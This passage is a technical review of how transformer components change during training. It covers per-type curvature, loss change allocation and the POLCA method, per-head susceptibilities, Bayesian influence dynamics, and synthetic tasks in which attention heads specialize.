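Research on larger transformers has mostly divided the weights by type. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks five types during the training of GPT-2 small and a 250-million-parameter LLaMA model. It estimates each type's average curvature from squared gradients, using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, and divides by the number of weights to get a version of the Fisher trace per weight.

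From flattest to sharpest, the order is:

1. Embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors
2. Query and key weights, which determine where heads attend
3. MLP weights
4. Value and output weights, which determine what heads write
5. Normalization weights, which rescale the vectors passed to each block

The order appears within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and then persists. It ranks types by average curvature per weight, so it does not show which type contributes most to the whole-model trace. A type with a hundred times another's average curvature but a thousandth as many weights contributes only a tenth as much.

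Two other studies confirm that block types differ but provide little evidence of when they change. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) finds that the eigenvalue distributions of transformer blocks are very different at initialization. In a one-block transformer that classifies handwritten digits, *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) finds the largest Hessian entries among the value weights both before and after training, and the entries grew overall. It covers only these two points in time, so it provides no turning point to compare.

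The only dated event, the appearance of the order among block types, does not look like a transition hidden from the whole-model signal, because whole-model curvature also changes a great deal early in training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that the largest eigenvalues of models with 93 and 170 million parameters fell sharply soon after training began. The two studies used different models and schedules, so the exact steps are not comparable, but both changes come early. The order among block types persists afterwards, but one block type could still turn at a time when the whole model does not, since all five curves could turn at different steps without crossing.

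Averaging by type would also hide most head-level events. It combines the query and key weights of every head in every layer into a single number, so two induction heads that form at different times would appear in the same curve. Separating the layers might help, but *The Sharpness Disparity Principle* finds no clear trend from layer to layer.

Even a clear turn in a block's curvature could come from a change in the scale of its weights. The same work shows that when weights multiply each other, the gradient for each one grows as that weight shrinks. For the loss (uv − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same product. The traces for u and v are both 2 at (1, 1), but they are 0.02 and 200 at (10, 0.1). The exact LLC is 1/2 at both settings, for each weight alone and for the two together. A head's value and output weights also multiply each other, so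 its trace could rise or fall with no change in what the head does.

Curvature can also change before performance does. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained a toy transformer that applies one attention layer three times. Many of its Hessian eigenvalues first shrank towards zero, then new, larger ones appeared, and finally the distribution settled. Accuracy did not improve immediately when the larger eigenvalues appeared, but on the harder sequences it later rose from about 45% to 55%. In a version that applied the layer only once, the eigenvalues stayed nearly the same after the start of training and accuracy on the harder sequences stalled. These results compare curvature with accuracy, so the reference model's head traces, though noisy, are still more direct evidence about the timing of one component relative to the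 whole model.

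## Splitting the loss by example and by direction in weight space

A change spread over many heads may leave every head's curve smooth. To detect it, researchers can split each change in the loss among individual examples and directions in weight space, then look for examples that improve together. They do not have to guess beforehand which part of the model will change.

### Crediting weights with changes in the loss

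*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced *loss change allocation*, which divides every change in the training loss among the weights. Over a short stretch of training, each weight's share is roughly the slope of the loss with respect to that weight times the change in the weight. Suppose two weights have slopes of −2 and 1 and change by 0.1 and 0.05. Their shares are −0.2 and +0.05, so the loss falls by 0.15, and the second weight's change offsets part of the decrease from the first.

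Lan and colleagues add up such shares along the whole training path, using a numerical integrator to keep the total close to the real change in loss. Unlike restricted learning coefficients, the shares can be summed over a neuron or a layer. They found that some entire layers raised the loss overall, because they moved on average against the training gradient. They suspect that these layers oscillate during training and lag behind the rest. The average loss can therefore fall steadily while one layer's movement raises it.

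This method uses the loss on the whole dataset, so it can identify which weights are involved in a change but not which examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues adapted it to identify both in projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). They split the loss change for each example separately, and they divide it among directions in weight space instead of single weights. A direction b is a list of numbers, one per weight, whose squares add up to one. Moving along it changes many weights at once in fixed proportions.

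### POLCA step by step

1. Go through the checkpoints in order. At each one, find the direction in which the average loss curves most steeply, ignoring anything that lies along directions already collected, and add it to the collection. These directions are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian.
2. For every example and every collected direction, estimate how much the model's movement along that direction changed the example's loss between one checkpoint and the next.
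3. Add up these changes over training. The result is one curve per example and direction, the *projected loss*.
4. Discard any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
5. Group the remaining curves by shape, separately for each direction. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, sets aside curves that fit no group.

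To first order, the change in step 2 for example x is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

Here θ_t stands for the weights at checkpoint t, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is the distance the model moved along b.

The second-order version adds

½ λ_t(x, b) · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩²

where λ_t(x, b) is the curvature of the example's loss along b. This corrects for a slope that changes during the step, which matters because step 1 deliberately selects steep directions. If the slope is −2, the curvature is 40 and the model moves by 0.1, the first-order term gives a fall of 0.2. The second-order term gives a rise of 0.2, so the loss does not change. The model has crossed a narrow valley and stopped at the same height on the other side.

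Calculating this curvature for every example would take a lot of compute, so Kangaslahti and colleagues instead scale the average curvature by how much the example's slope changed relative to the average slope. The correction was small in their experiments.

Clustering each direction separately lets one token belong to several groups. This addresses polygenic tokens, whose loss drops at several points in training as the model acquires different skills. If those skills depend on different directions, the token's single loss curve splits into several simpler ones.

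### When a breakthrough counts as hidden

For a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues date the breakthrough to the step t with the greatest acceleration, meaning the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

They average this step over the examples in a cluster. The breakthrough is *hidden* if the average falls after the ordinary loss has flattened.

This definition does not require an abrupt change, since even a noisy curve without one has a step of greatest acceleration. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe this step as the start of a breakthrough, which is correct for a rising curve such as accuracy. For a falling loss, the sign of the printed expression makes it largest near the end of the drop, where the fall slows down. For example, for a logistic drop centred on step 900 with a time scale of 100 steps and Δ set to 100, the expression peaks at about step 1,040. If the ordinary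 loss flattens at step 1,000, this drop counts as hidden, although nearly three quarters of it came before then.

### Learning to carry in addition

The main test uses a task whose skills are known. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two 3-digit numbers. They trained it for 10,000 steps, but its average loss flattened after about 1,000. They tracked the loss on 5,000 output digits from 1,250 held-out sums every 20 steps, and collected 50 directions.

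Each output digit has a position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones), and some digits also need a carry. In 248 + 137, for example, the ones add up to 15, so the model has to add 1 to the tens. Digits in different positions have clearly different loss curves, and clustering those curves recovers the positions fairly well, but not whether a digit needs a carry.

The table gives the *purity* of the best carry cluster (the fraction of its digits that need a carry) and its share of all clustered carry digits. The last column covers every cluster a method produced.

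| What the clustering uses | Best purity | Share of carries in that cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Per-weight attribution | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, first order only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |
| POLCA, checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |

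If the input digits are uniformly random, about 45% of the tens digits and 49.5% of the hundreds digits need a carry, so a purity of 0.514 is hardly better than chance. POLCA's purity of 0.973 is far above chance. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though the method can look for a good cluster in up to 50 directions, because every cluster has at least 150 digits and the purity of a randomly chosen one would have a standard deviation of only about 0.04.

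The comparison with per-weight attribution is less fair. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only the 50 weights with the largest final values, out of more than 9 million. A large weight can contribute little to carrying, so a better choice of weights might have narrowed the gap.

#### What the choice of directions changes

In the last row of the table, random directions group the carries almost as cleanly as the Hessian directions do, but only 3% of their clusters have hidden breakthroughs. Examples that need the same skill seem to have similar gradients along almost any direction, but finding the late breakthroughs depends on using directions of high curvature.

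Purity is therefore good evidence that POLCA groups examples by skill, but it reveals little about when the model learned that skill. The 35.5% of clusters with hidden breakthroughs include all kinds, and Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report which of them contain carries. The table would look the same if the model had mostly learned carrying before step 1,000.

The late breakthroughs may reflect real conceptual progress that the model makes along high-curvature directions late in training. They could also come from oscillation. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that training tends to oscillate in these directions, and a large late oscillation could produce the point of greatest acceleration. Step 4 removes a direction if its net effect is harmful, but keeps one that oscillates and still ends with a slightly lower loss.

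Kangaslahti and colleagues also tried Hessians from a sliding window of checkpoints and from the end of training, and kept the version that worked best on addition. They regard the ideal choice of directions as an open question. A single eigenvector might combine several concepts. Non-orthogonal directions might separate them better, but their contributions could no longer be added together.

#### Discarded tokens

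On average, step 4 removes 2,361 of the 5,000 digits for each direction. Some selection is reasonable because a direction need not matter for every example, but this rule removes exactly the digits whose loss the movement increased. The remaining data therefore looks more like progress than the full data would.

A token's projected loss can also fall without its prediction improving. Suppose a token's loss is 3 − u + v, and training raises both u and v by 1. The projected loss falls by 1 along u and rises by 1 along v, so the actual loss stays at 3. Step 4 keeps the token for u and drops it for v, so only the improvement remains. Some hidden breakthroughs may be offset in this way, leaving the model's predictions no better than before. Ablating along the direction, or measuring accuracy on the clustered examples before and after the breakthrough, would help distinguish these from breakthroughs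 that improve predictions.

### Grammatical clusters in English

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, for 14,000 steps and about 115 million tokens. They tracked 12,600 held-out tokens every 200 steps. They collected 30 directions and dropped four because the average projected loss rose.

Nobody knows this model's true skills in advance, so the clusters need labels. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. It gave a cluster a simple label, such as "follows a punctuation mark", if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of the cluster's tokens at one of these four positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then read the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster and refined the labels by hand.

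One cluster contains cases in which the model has to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss drops suddenly while its ordinary loss stays smooth. Another direction separates noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similarly structured phrases that do not, such as list items. When the projected loss of one of these two clusters falls, the other's rises, and the falls are larger than the rises. Averaging over both would hide much of this movement. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the ordinary loss curves instead, the only breakthroughs came very early in training.

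The English result is more tentative than the addition result. The labels cover only patterns that parts of speech can describe, so the method probably misses other meaningful clusters. There is also no figure for how often random groups of tokens would get a simple label, which could be fairly often with four positions and some very common parts of speech. The filter also discards more tokens here, an average of 6,656 of the 12,600 per direction.

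POLCA would be harder to use on larger models. Computing Hessian eigenvectors takes a lot of compute, although directions that take less compute to find might work for grouping examples. The need for frequent checkpoints is harder to avoid, because the slope-and-curvature approximation is reliable only over short steps and the clustering needs detailed curves (the English curves have about 70 points each). The reference model's checkpoints, saved every 10 steps, would be frequent enough, but Kangaslahti and colleagues did not use that model.

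POLCA thus identifies the examples and the direction in weight space involved in a change, but not the head, since each direction spreads over all the layers. Adding up a direction's squared entries for each head would show where it is concentrated, but the published results do not include this. The only whole-model boundary in the comparison is the point where the average loss flattens in the addition task. The whole-model LLC might well have turning points after step 1,000 in that task, in which case some of the breakthroughs would show up in the LLC but not in the average loss.

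### One head and one token

The susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues developed keep the division into heads and split the data down to single tokens. The sampler again perturbs one head's weights around the checkpoint. For each perturbation, the researchers record φ, the rise in the model's average loss L, and ℓ, the loss on one particular token in its context. The token's susceptibility for that head is

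χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the perturbations. It is negative when perturbations that harm the model overall harm this token more than the average token. Baker and colleagues then speak of *expression*, since the head seems to help predict the token. A positive value means that the token suffers less than average or even benefits, and they call this *suppression*.

Susceptibility depends on a token's context as well as the token itself. For head 0:0 on scientific papers, susceptibilities for the token "to" form two separate groups, positive for ordinary uses of the word and negative for uses inside mathematical typesetting commands. Averaging over the two groups would hide this difference.

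Averages over a whole dataset lose even more information. On a large sample of web text, the positive susceptibilities of head 0:0 add up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so the two nearly cancel. Per-token values can also explain an average. Head 0:1 responds to computer code much more negatively than head 0:0 does. Space tokens account for slightly less than a third of the gap between the two heads' negative totals, because code contains many spaces and 0:1 responds more strongly to each one.

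A head's susceptibility also depends on the rest of the model, because the estimator averages φ over perturbations of the head alone but averages ℓ − L over perturbations of the whole model. This difference adds a term to the covariance, and part of that term is the same for every head up to a scale factor. The scale factor is the head's average rise in loss, which is proportional to its weight-restricted LLC. The shared part may be one reason a single pattern common to all heads accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

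#### The spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues tracked these responses through the reference model's training. They sorted tokens into types, such as tokens that start a word, tokens that end one, digits and spaces, and averaged the susceptibilities within each type. The averages change rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, which roughly covers LM2 and LM3. During this period the heads increasingly express tokens that start a word and suppress tokens that end one, as if the model were learning where words begin and end.

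The whole-model LLC rises in LM2 and falls in LM3, but Wang, Baker and colleagues do not report a matching turn in the susceptibilities at the boundary. The division into words may develop continuously across the boundary. Alternatively, a turn may have gone unnoticed because the researchers read the curves by eye and did not test for turning points with an equivalent of the plateau rule.

They also treated each token's sixteen susceptibilities, one per head, as a point in sixteen dimensions. They plotted 260,000 tokens this way using UMAP, which draws such points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. At the end of training, most tokens lie in one long body. Spaces that follow runs of other spaces stick out from it, and the researchers named this group the *spacing fin*.

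Hoogland and colleagues did not identify this development when they described the five stages. They used the LLC curve to date the stages, but they had to choose which behaviours to measure within each one, and they chose word sequences, position and induction. Susceptibilities cover every token type at once, so an unexpected group can stand out. Here they add more information about what the model learned in a known period than about when it learned it.

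UMAP can create clusters that are not in the data, so the fin needs other support. The separation at step 9,000 persisted when the researchers raised the number of neighbours UMAP considers from 45 to 125. They also computed average susceptibilities directly and found that these shift as the number of preceding spaces grows. This check is stronger because it does not depend on UMAP. However, the fin is not visible in a plot of the three main patterns of variation, which suggests that it is a small part of the overall response.

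All four training runs end with a spacing fin. In the first run, a cluster of spaces separates from the main body of the map and later rejoins it. The second run shows a similar separation, but the third and fourth do not. The final arrangement is therefore more reproducible than the path to it, so a detached cluster would be a poor basis for a general stage boundary.

The dates are also coarse, because Wang, Baker and colleagues mapped only four checkpoints (steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900), which they chose from the LLC stages. The fin could have first separated anywhere in an 8,100-step interval that contains both the peak and the trough of the whole-model LLC. Susceptibilities locate the change in both the data and the weights, down to a token and a head, but the published maps cannot show whether it coincides with a whole-model boundary or falls between two.

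In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed the dependence on UMAP by clustering the susceptibilities directly. In Pythia-14M, they found 510 clusters with recognizable content, including logical connectives, exponents and commas in lists of email addresses. They analysed a trained model, so their results don't show when the clusters formed during training, but the same procedure could be run on a series of checkpoints.

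### Influence over the course of training

An *influence function* estimates how the model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used a Bayesian version, in which the influence of example i on example j is

−Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

The covariance is over perturbations of all the weights. A negative value means the two losses rise and fall together, so giving example i more weight should lower the loss on example j. Influence is closely related to a susceptibility, with the loss on a second example in place of the head. It can therefore show which pairs of examples a change involves and when the change happens, but not where in the weights it happens.

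#### Why influence should peak

Lee and colleagues predict that influence can change sign during training and peak at transitions. Their argument assumes a Bayesian learner that is moving from one region of weight space, U, to another, V. Suppose it assigns probability π to V. The covariance then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each region. The other comes from the difference between them:

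π(1 − π) · (change in ℓ_i from U to V) · (change in ℓ_j from U to V)

If both losses fall by 2 nats in the transition, this second part is 0.04 when π is 1%, 0.36 when π is 10% and 1 when π is 50%. It then declines symmetrically as π approaches 1. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of the transition, most strongly for the examples whose losses change most. If one loss falls and the other rises, the second part has the opposite sign and can temporarily reverse the influence.

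Real training has one set of weights at a time, not a probability for each region. The sampler stays close to a single checkpoint, so it would visit both regions only if they were close together. Lee and colleagues accept that the link between Bayesian learning and gradient training is the main gap in the theory, so the prediction needs experimental support.

#### A network that learns categories

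The first test uses a linear network with two layers of weights, a type whose training dynamics Saxe and colleagues had solved. The network learns the features of eight living things in stages, distinguishing first animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then finer categories such as dogs and cats.

While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" improves its performance on "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" worsens its performance on "sparrow". The peaks in influence occur when the network's internal representations of the two groups separate.

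Lee and colleagues compared this with the effect of retraining the network without "dog" and found a similar pattern. The match is close partly because they chose the sampling settings whose results agreed best with those from retraining. A formula for the influence, derived from the known training dynamics, also gave this pattern.

They then removed "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points in training. The effect on "cat" was largest around epoch 6,000, when the measured influence also peaks. The effect on "sparrow" was largest earlier, as expected for an animal that shares only the broader category with dogs. This is direct evidence that the influence curve shows when an example matters, at least in a network with eight examples and cleanly separated stages.

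#### Induction in language models

In the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated sequence begins to change at about step 128. It strengthens until about step 30,000 and then weakens. Lee and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work on when Pythia models develop induction. But the public checkpoints are too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show the transition in detail.

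They therefore trained a new Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. For test data, they made sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeats the first, so only induction can help predict the tokens. No two sequences shared a token. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low. The induction scores of the relevant heads, which measure how strongly they attend to the right earlier token, began to rise just before the influence did.

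This supports the prediction of a sharp change, although the theory predicts a peak rather than a levelling off. One reason for the difference may be that Lee and colleagues used correlations here because they are more stable than covariances. A correlation divides the covariance by the spreads of the two losses, which also grow during a transition, so it need not peak and decline as the covariance should.

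#### Giving induction more weight at different times

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test in a language model by changing the training itself. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on 13 million sequences from the Pile for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for a single 500-step window, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. All runs, including a control without the extra weight, used the same starting weights and data order.

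In the control run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000, and their score peaked at about step 9,000. The influence between induction tokens became more negative slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that. The effect of the extra weight followed this curve:

- In the earliest windows, it delayed induction or prevented stable induction heads from forming.
- In the window from 2,000 to 2,500, it made little difference to when they formed, though the score stayed high for longer afterwards.
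- In the windows that began at 4,000 and 5,000, the induction score rose quickly during the window itself, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

The same data therefore had opposite effects at different times. Because the runs were otherwise identical, the timing of the extra weight must have caused the differences. But each window has only one run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across initializations. Lee and colleagues also tracked influence only for the first 6,000 steps, before induction heads form in the control run. The experiment thus shows that falling influence marks a period in which the model is receptive to induction data, but it does not test whether influence peaks at the transition.

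Lee and colleagues also did not compare influence with a whole-model boundary. They checked their language-model curves against induction scores and earlier findings about induction, but did not compute the whole-model LLC or look for turning points in the average loss of the same runs. The 3-million-parameter run would be small enough for such a comparison. Its influence curve begins to steepen about 5,000 steps before the induction heads form, so an LLC curve for that run could show whether this early change is undetectable in the whole-model LLC or belongs to a stage that the LLC already marks.

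## Synthetic tasks in which the head transitions are known

On natural text, nobody knows in advance which heads will specialize or when. Researchers can instead design a task whose solution gives each head a known function, then check whether the loss curve bends when a head starts performing that function.

The models in these studies have ten heads or fewer, and each learns a single task. Hardly anything besides a head's transition changes the loss at the same time, so the transition is much easier to see than in a language model. A transition that shows in the loss of these small models could still be hidden in the loss of a larger one. But if a head can change without affecting the loss even in a small model, such a change would probably not show in the whole-model curves of larger models either.

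### A shared direction first, then separate ones

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model that has to pick the one relevant token out of a sequence of L tokens. Each token is a vector of D random numbers, and the relevant one also contains a signal. In the simplest version, the signal has two parts. One points in the same direction in every sequence, and the other lies along a second direction with a random sign in each sequence.

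Each head has one vector of weights. It scores every token by its dot product with that vector, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. The model's output is the plain average over its H heads. For large D, the loss is the average over sequences of

Σ (t_ℓ − ā_ℓ)²

where the sum runs over the tokens ℓ. The target t_ℓ is 1 for the relevant token and 0 for the others, and ā_ℓ is the heads' average attention to token ℓ.

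If the initial weights are small, two numbers describe each head: its alignment p_h with the constant direction and its alignment q_h with the flipping one. Sagitova and colleagues expand the loss for small alignments. For an ordinary softmax and these two directions, their expansion becomes

loss ≈ 1 − 1/L − 2aμp̄ + a[1 − v(1 − 3/L)]q̄² − av(1 − 2/L)S

Here a = (L − 1)/L², μ is the strength of the constant signal, v is the variance of the flipping signal, and p̄ and q̄ are averages over the heads. S is the average squared distance of the q_h from q̄, so it measures how far the heads have separated along the flipping direction. The formula leaves out second-order terms in p_h.

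The two phases follow from the form of these terms:

1. **Shared phase.** The term −2aμp̄ is linear, so it pushes every head towards the constant direction with the same force from the start. The heads move together, and the time they need does not depend on D.
2. **Waiting.** The flipping signal averages to zero, so the loss has no linear term in q_h. A head with q_h = 0 would stay there. Random initialization gives the heads slightly different values, with a typical size of η/√D, where η sets the scale of the initial weights.
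3. **Separation.** The last term makes each difference q_h − q̄ grow at a rate proportional to its own size, as e^(cτ), where τ is the step count times the learning rate and c = (2av/H)(1 − 2/L). The average q̄ grows more slowly or shrinks, so the heads move apart.

The differences reach a fixed size δ after a time of

(1/c) · ln(δ√D/η)

With D = 10,000 and η = 1, a hundredfold increase takes a time of 4.6/c. In a two-head simulation of that size, the heads began to learn the constant direction at about τ = 1 and separated at about τ = 10. The constant signal was too strong for the expansion to give exact times, but the events occurred in the order it predicts.

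Separation helps because of the shape of the softmax. Suppose one of ten tokens is relevant and the other nine have scores of 0. A head that scores the relevant token 1 puts 23.2% of its attention on it, and a head that scores it −1 puts 3.9%. The average is 13.6%, more than the 10% of uniform attention. Heads with opposite alignments also respond in opposite ways to noise in the irrelevant tokens, so their errors partly cancel.

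#### Which term the loss records

The specialization term, −av(1 − 2/L)S, is proportional to the square of the separation, so the loss responds later than the heads do. When the separation is a tenth of a given size, the loss has made only a hundredth of the drop it makes at that size. If the approximation held throughout, the loss would complete its first tenth about 1.15/c later than the separation would, which is a quarter of the 4.6/c wait in the example above. The shared phase has no such delay because its term is linear.

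The variance v determines whether the second phase is visible or faint. The size of the drop at a given separation and the growth rate c are both proportional to v, so the slope of the loss is proportional to v². Halving v doubles the wait and makes the loss fall a quarter as steeply at the same separation.

Dilution occurs across heads as well as across tokens. If one of two heads moves a distance d from the other, S is d²/4. If one of sixteen moves the same distance from the rest, S is about 0.059d² and c is an eighth as large as with two heads, so the specialization term lowers the loss about 34 times more slowly.

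#### Several signals and spare heads

When the flipping signal has several directions, the heads learn them in order of decreasing variance. They learn two directions of equal variance at the same time, so neither the loss nor the alignments can be used to time those two transitions separately. With an ordinary softmax, each head learns a mixture of the directions, so a single head can be involved in several transitions.

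Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the separation becomes a true phase transition as D grows, in the sense that the time at which it occurs, divided by ln(√D/η), tends to a fixed value. They support this with a heuristic argument and 100 simulated runs per setting. They also found consistent separation times in a task that uses images of handwritten digits, provided the initial weights were small.

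In the pruning experiment, a model with about as many heads as signal directions performed almost as well as the full model. With eight heads and four directions, about four heads were spare. A transition in a spare head may have little effect on the loss, even in this simple setting.

### Heads that compete and then divide the work

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) also reports that a shared phase comes first. In the paper's task, the next token depends on the previous twelve, which form three groups of four positions. The groups differ in how strongly they influence the next token. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by giving each head one group.

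At t = 60 in training, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By t = 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two stayed. By t = 1,000, each head had its own group. The model's predictions changed in the same order. They were closest first to a predictor that uses only the first group, then to one that uses two, and finally to one that uses all three.

In a simplified version of the model, the loss also had three distinct stages when the groups differed clearly in importance. When the differences were smaller, the stages overlapped. When the groups were equally important, the model learned them in two stages, first one group and then the other two together. The loss still showed correctly when the second stage occurred, but not how many heads had specialized. When the heads started out identical, they stayed identical, and the model learned only one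 pattern.

#### The size of each drop

For a regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues prove that the loss is

½‖G − P‖² + a constant

where G contains the true patterns and P the learned ones. The patterns are orthogonal, so their errors simply add. If pattern k has strength m_k, learning it completely lowers the loss by m_k²/2. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the loss above the constant starts at 10.5 and falls to 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A head that takes up a new pattern must therefore lower the loss, although a pattern a tenth as strong as another causes a drop only a hundredth as large.

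#### Changes that leave the loss alone

The same model also has head-level changes that need not affect the loss. While all three heads share the dominant pattern, each supplies a third of it. When one head moves to a new pattern, the other two must each supply half of the dominant one. If they adjust as fast as the first head leaves, the total for the dominant pattern stays the same. The loss then changes only because of the new pattern, although all three heads have changed.

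A second example from the theory uses the patterns of strength 4 and 2, with the departing head attending only to the position for the second pattern. The model makes the same predictions if that head splits its attention equally between the two positions and doubles its output weights, provided the other heads cancel the unwanted part of its output. The loss is the same in both states and in a family of states between them.

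In a simplified version of the dynamics, Yüksel and colleagues show that the head's attention eventually moves entirely to the second position. An attention curve could therefore keep changing after the loss has reached its new plateau. The drift is probably too gradual to count as a hidden transition, because its speed depends on how much of the head's attention is still on irrelevant positions. The cancellation also occurs in a small transformer trained on the original task, where the researchers saw the same negative contributions from the other heads.

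### A single copying head

Whether the loss drops abruptly can also depend on the type of attention. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer model with one head that has to output the token before each position, which is the job of the previous-token head in an induction circuit. The paper summarizes the head's attention with two numbers, which measure how much it attends to all positions equally and how much it attends to the previous position.

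The theory is Bayesian and predicts, for each number of training examples, the most probable attention pattern given the data and the prior. The transition therefore occurs across separately trained models as the amount of data changes, rather than over the steps of one training run. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the predictions by Bayesian sampling and by ordinary training with Adam.

With softmax attention, the preferred pattern is nearly uniform attention when there is little data and copying when there is more. The two patterns are equally good at about 300 examples, where the preference jumps from one to the other and the loss drops sharply. This is the same kind of jump as in the free-energy example used to motivate the plateau rule.

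With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the preferred pattern changes without a jump. The head first contributes nothing, and at 100 examples it attends to all tokens equally. The copying pattern then develops gradually and is clear at 800 examples. The loss falls early, plateaus, and then declines slowly. In both versions the loss follows the changes in the head, so a smooth loss curve sometimes reflects a gradual change in the head rather than concealing an abrupt one.

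This is the easiest case for a whole-model signal, because there is no second head whose changes could offset or obscure the first head's.

### Three circuits that can solve the same task

The loss might show when a skill appears without showing which heads provide it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) provides a setting for testing this. Its transformer has three layers with one head each. The model receives four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and must predict that token's partner.

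The two heads of an induction circuit can be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Seven *circuit units* describe all three options. Each unit is a specific pattern of weights with an adjustable strength:

- Two units make a head attend to the previous token.
- Three make a later head look for a match with the current token.
- Two pass the token that the later head finds to the output.

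Each circuit uses one unit of each kind, and some units belong to two circuits. Musat and colleagues restricted training to these seven strengths. They varied the initial strengths of two matching units across several thousand runs. To identify the winning circuit in each run, they kept only one circuit at a time and measured the loss.

Which circuit won depended on the initial strengths, often with sharp boundaries between outcomes, but not simply on which circuit started strongest. For example, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only when a matching unit from the rival circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started strong. The researchers suggest that this unit helps by holding back the third circuit, in layers 1 and 3.

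#### Do different winners leave different loss curves?

For twelve of the random seeds, Musat and colleagues plot the training loss above the strengths of the seven units. They identify the winners by ablation and by which units grow together, not from the loss. They do not compare the loss curves of runs with different winners, so they do not establish whether the curves can be told apart.

The three circuits are likely to be hard to distinguish by their loss, because they do the same computation in different layers. In this idealized architecture, if only one circuit were active, the loss would depend on its three strengths in the same way whichever layers it used. The final loss would not distinguish them either, because training stops once the loss falls below 0.5.

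The timing of the drop could still differ between seeds, since competition may slow some circuits more than others. But the seeds' different initial strengths also affect timing. A fair test would compare runs on either side of a sharp border, where the initial strengths are nearly equal but different circuits win. If their loss curves matched, the loss would show when induction appears but not which heads perform it.

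#### Memorization that delays induction

In a two-layer version, Musat and colleagues let a memorizing solution compete with the induction circuit. Some tokens are common and usually have a fixed partner, which the model can memorize. Others are rare, so only the context reveals their partner. The model learns the memorized pairs first. If f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is the share of common tokens with an unusual partner, memorization then reduces the gradient for the induction circuit to a fraction of about

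f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

If both shares are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, and induction can improve only that 19% of the data once memorization is complete. Memorization therefore delays the transition and reduces its effect on the average loss. Most synthetic tasks leave out this kind of interaction, but it is likely to be common in natural text, where models can memorize word sequences before induction develops.

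### Sorting numbers while the LLC falls

The studies so far compare heads with the loss, but Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, also measured the whole-model LLC. They trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. To follow the heads, they mapped which numbers each head copies to the output. They also tracked the *circuit rank*, the combined rank of the matrices that describe where the heads attend and what they copy.

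| Stage | Loss | LLC | Circuit rank | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning (about 100 steps) | Falls steeply | Rises | Constant | Begin to copy numbers |
| Head overlap | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Constant | Copy overlapping ranges |
| Vocabulary splitting | Falls | Falls | Falls | Copy separate ranges |

All three whole-model curves change as the heads divide the numbers between them. However, the loss falls at this stage only on lists like those in training, not on lists whose numbers lie closer together, so the choice of test data affects whether the transition is visible.

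When the researchers trained the model on such closely spaced lists instead, the heads first split the numbers between them. The first head's share then shrank while the LLC kept falling. When the LLC reached its minimum, that head began to suppress the numbers that the other head copied. Removing that head at the end of training left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly. The LLC minimum is therefore a useful marker of a role change that matters little for the final loss.

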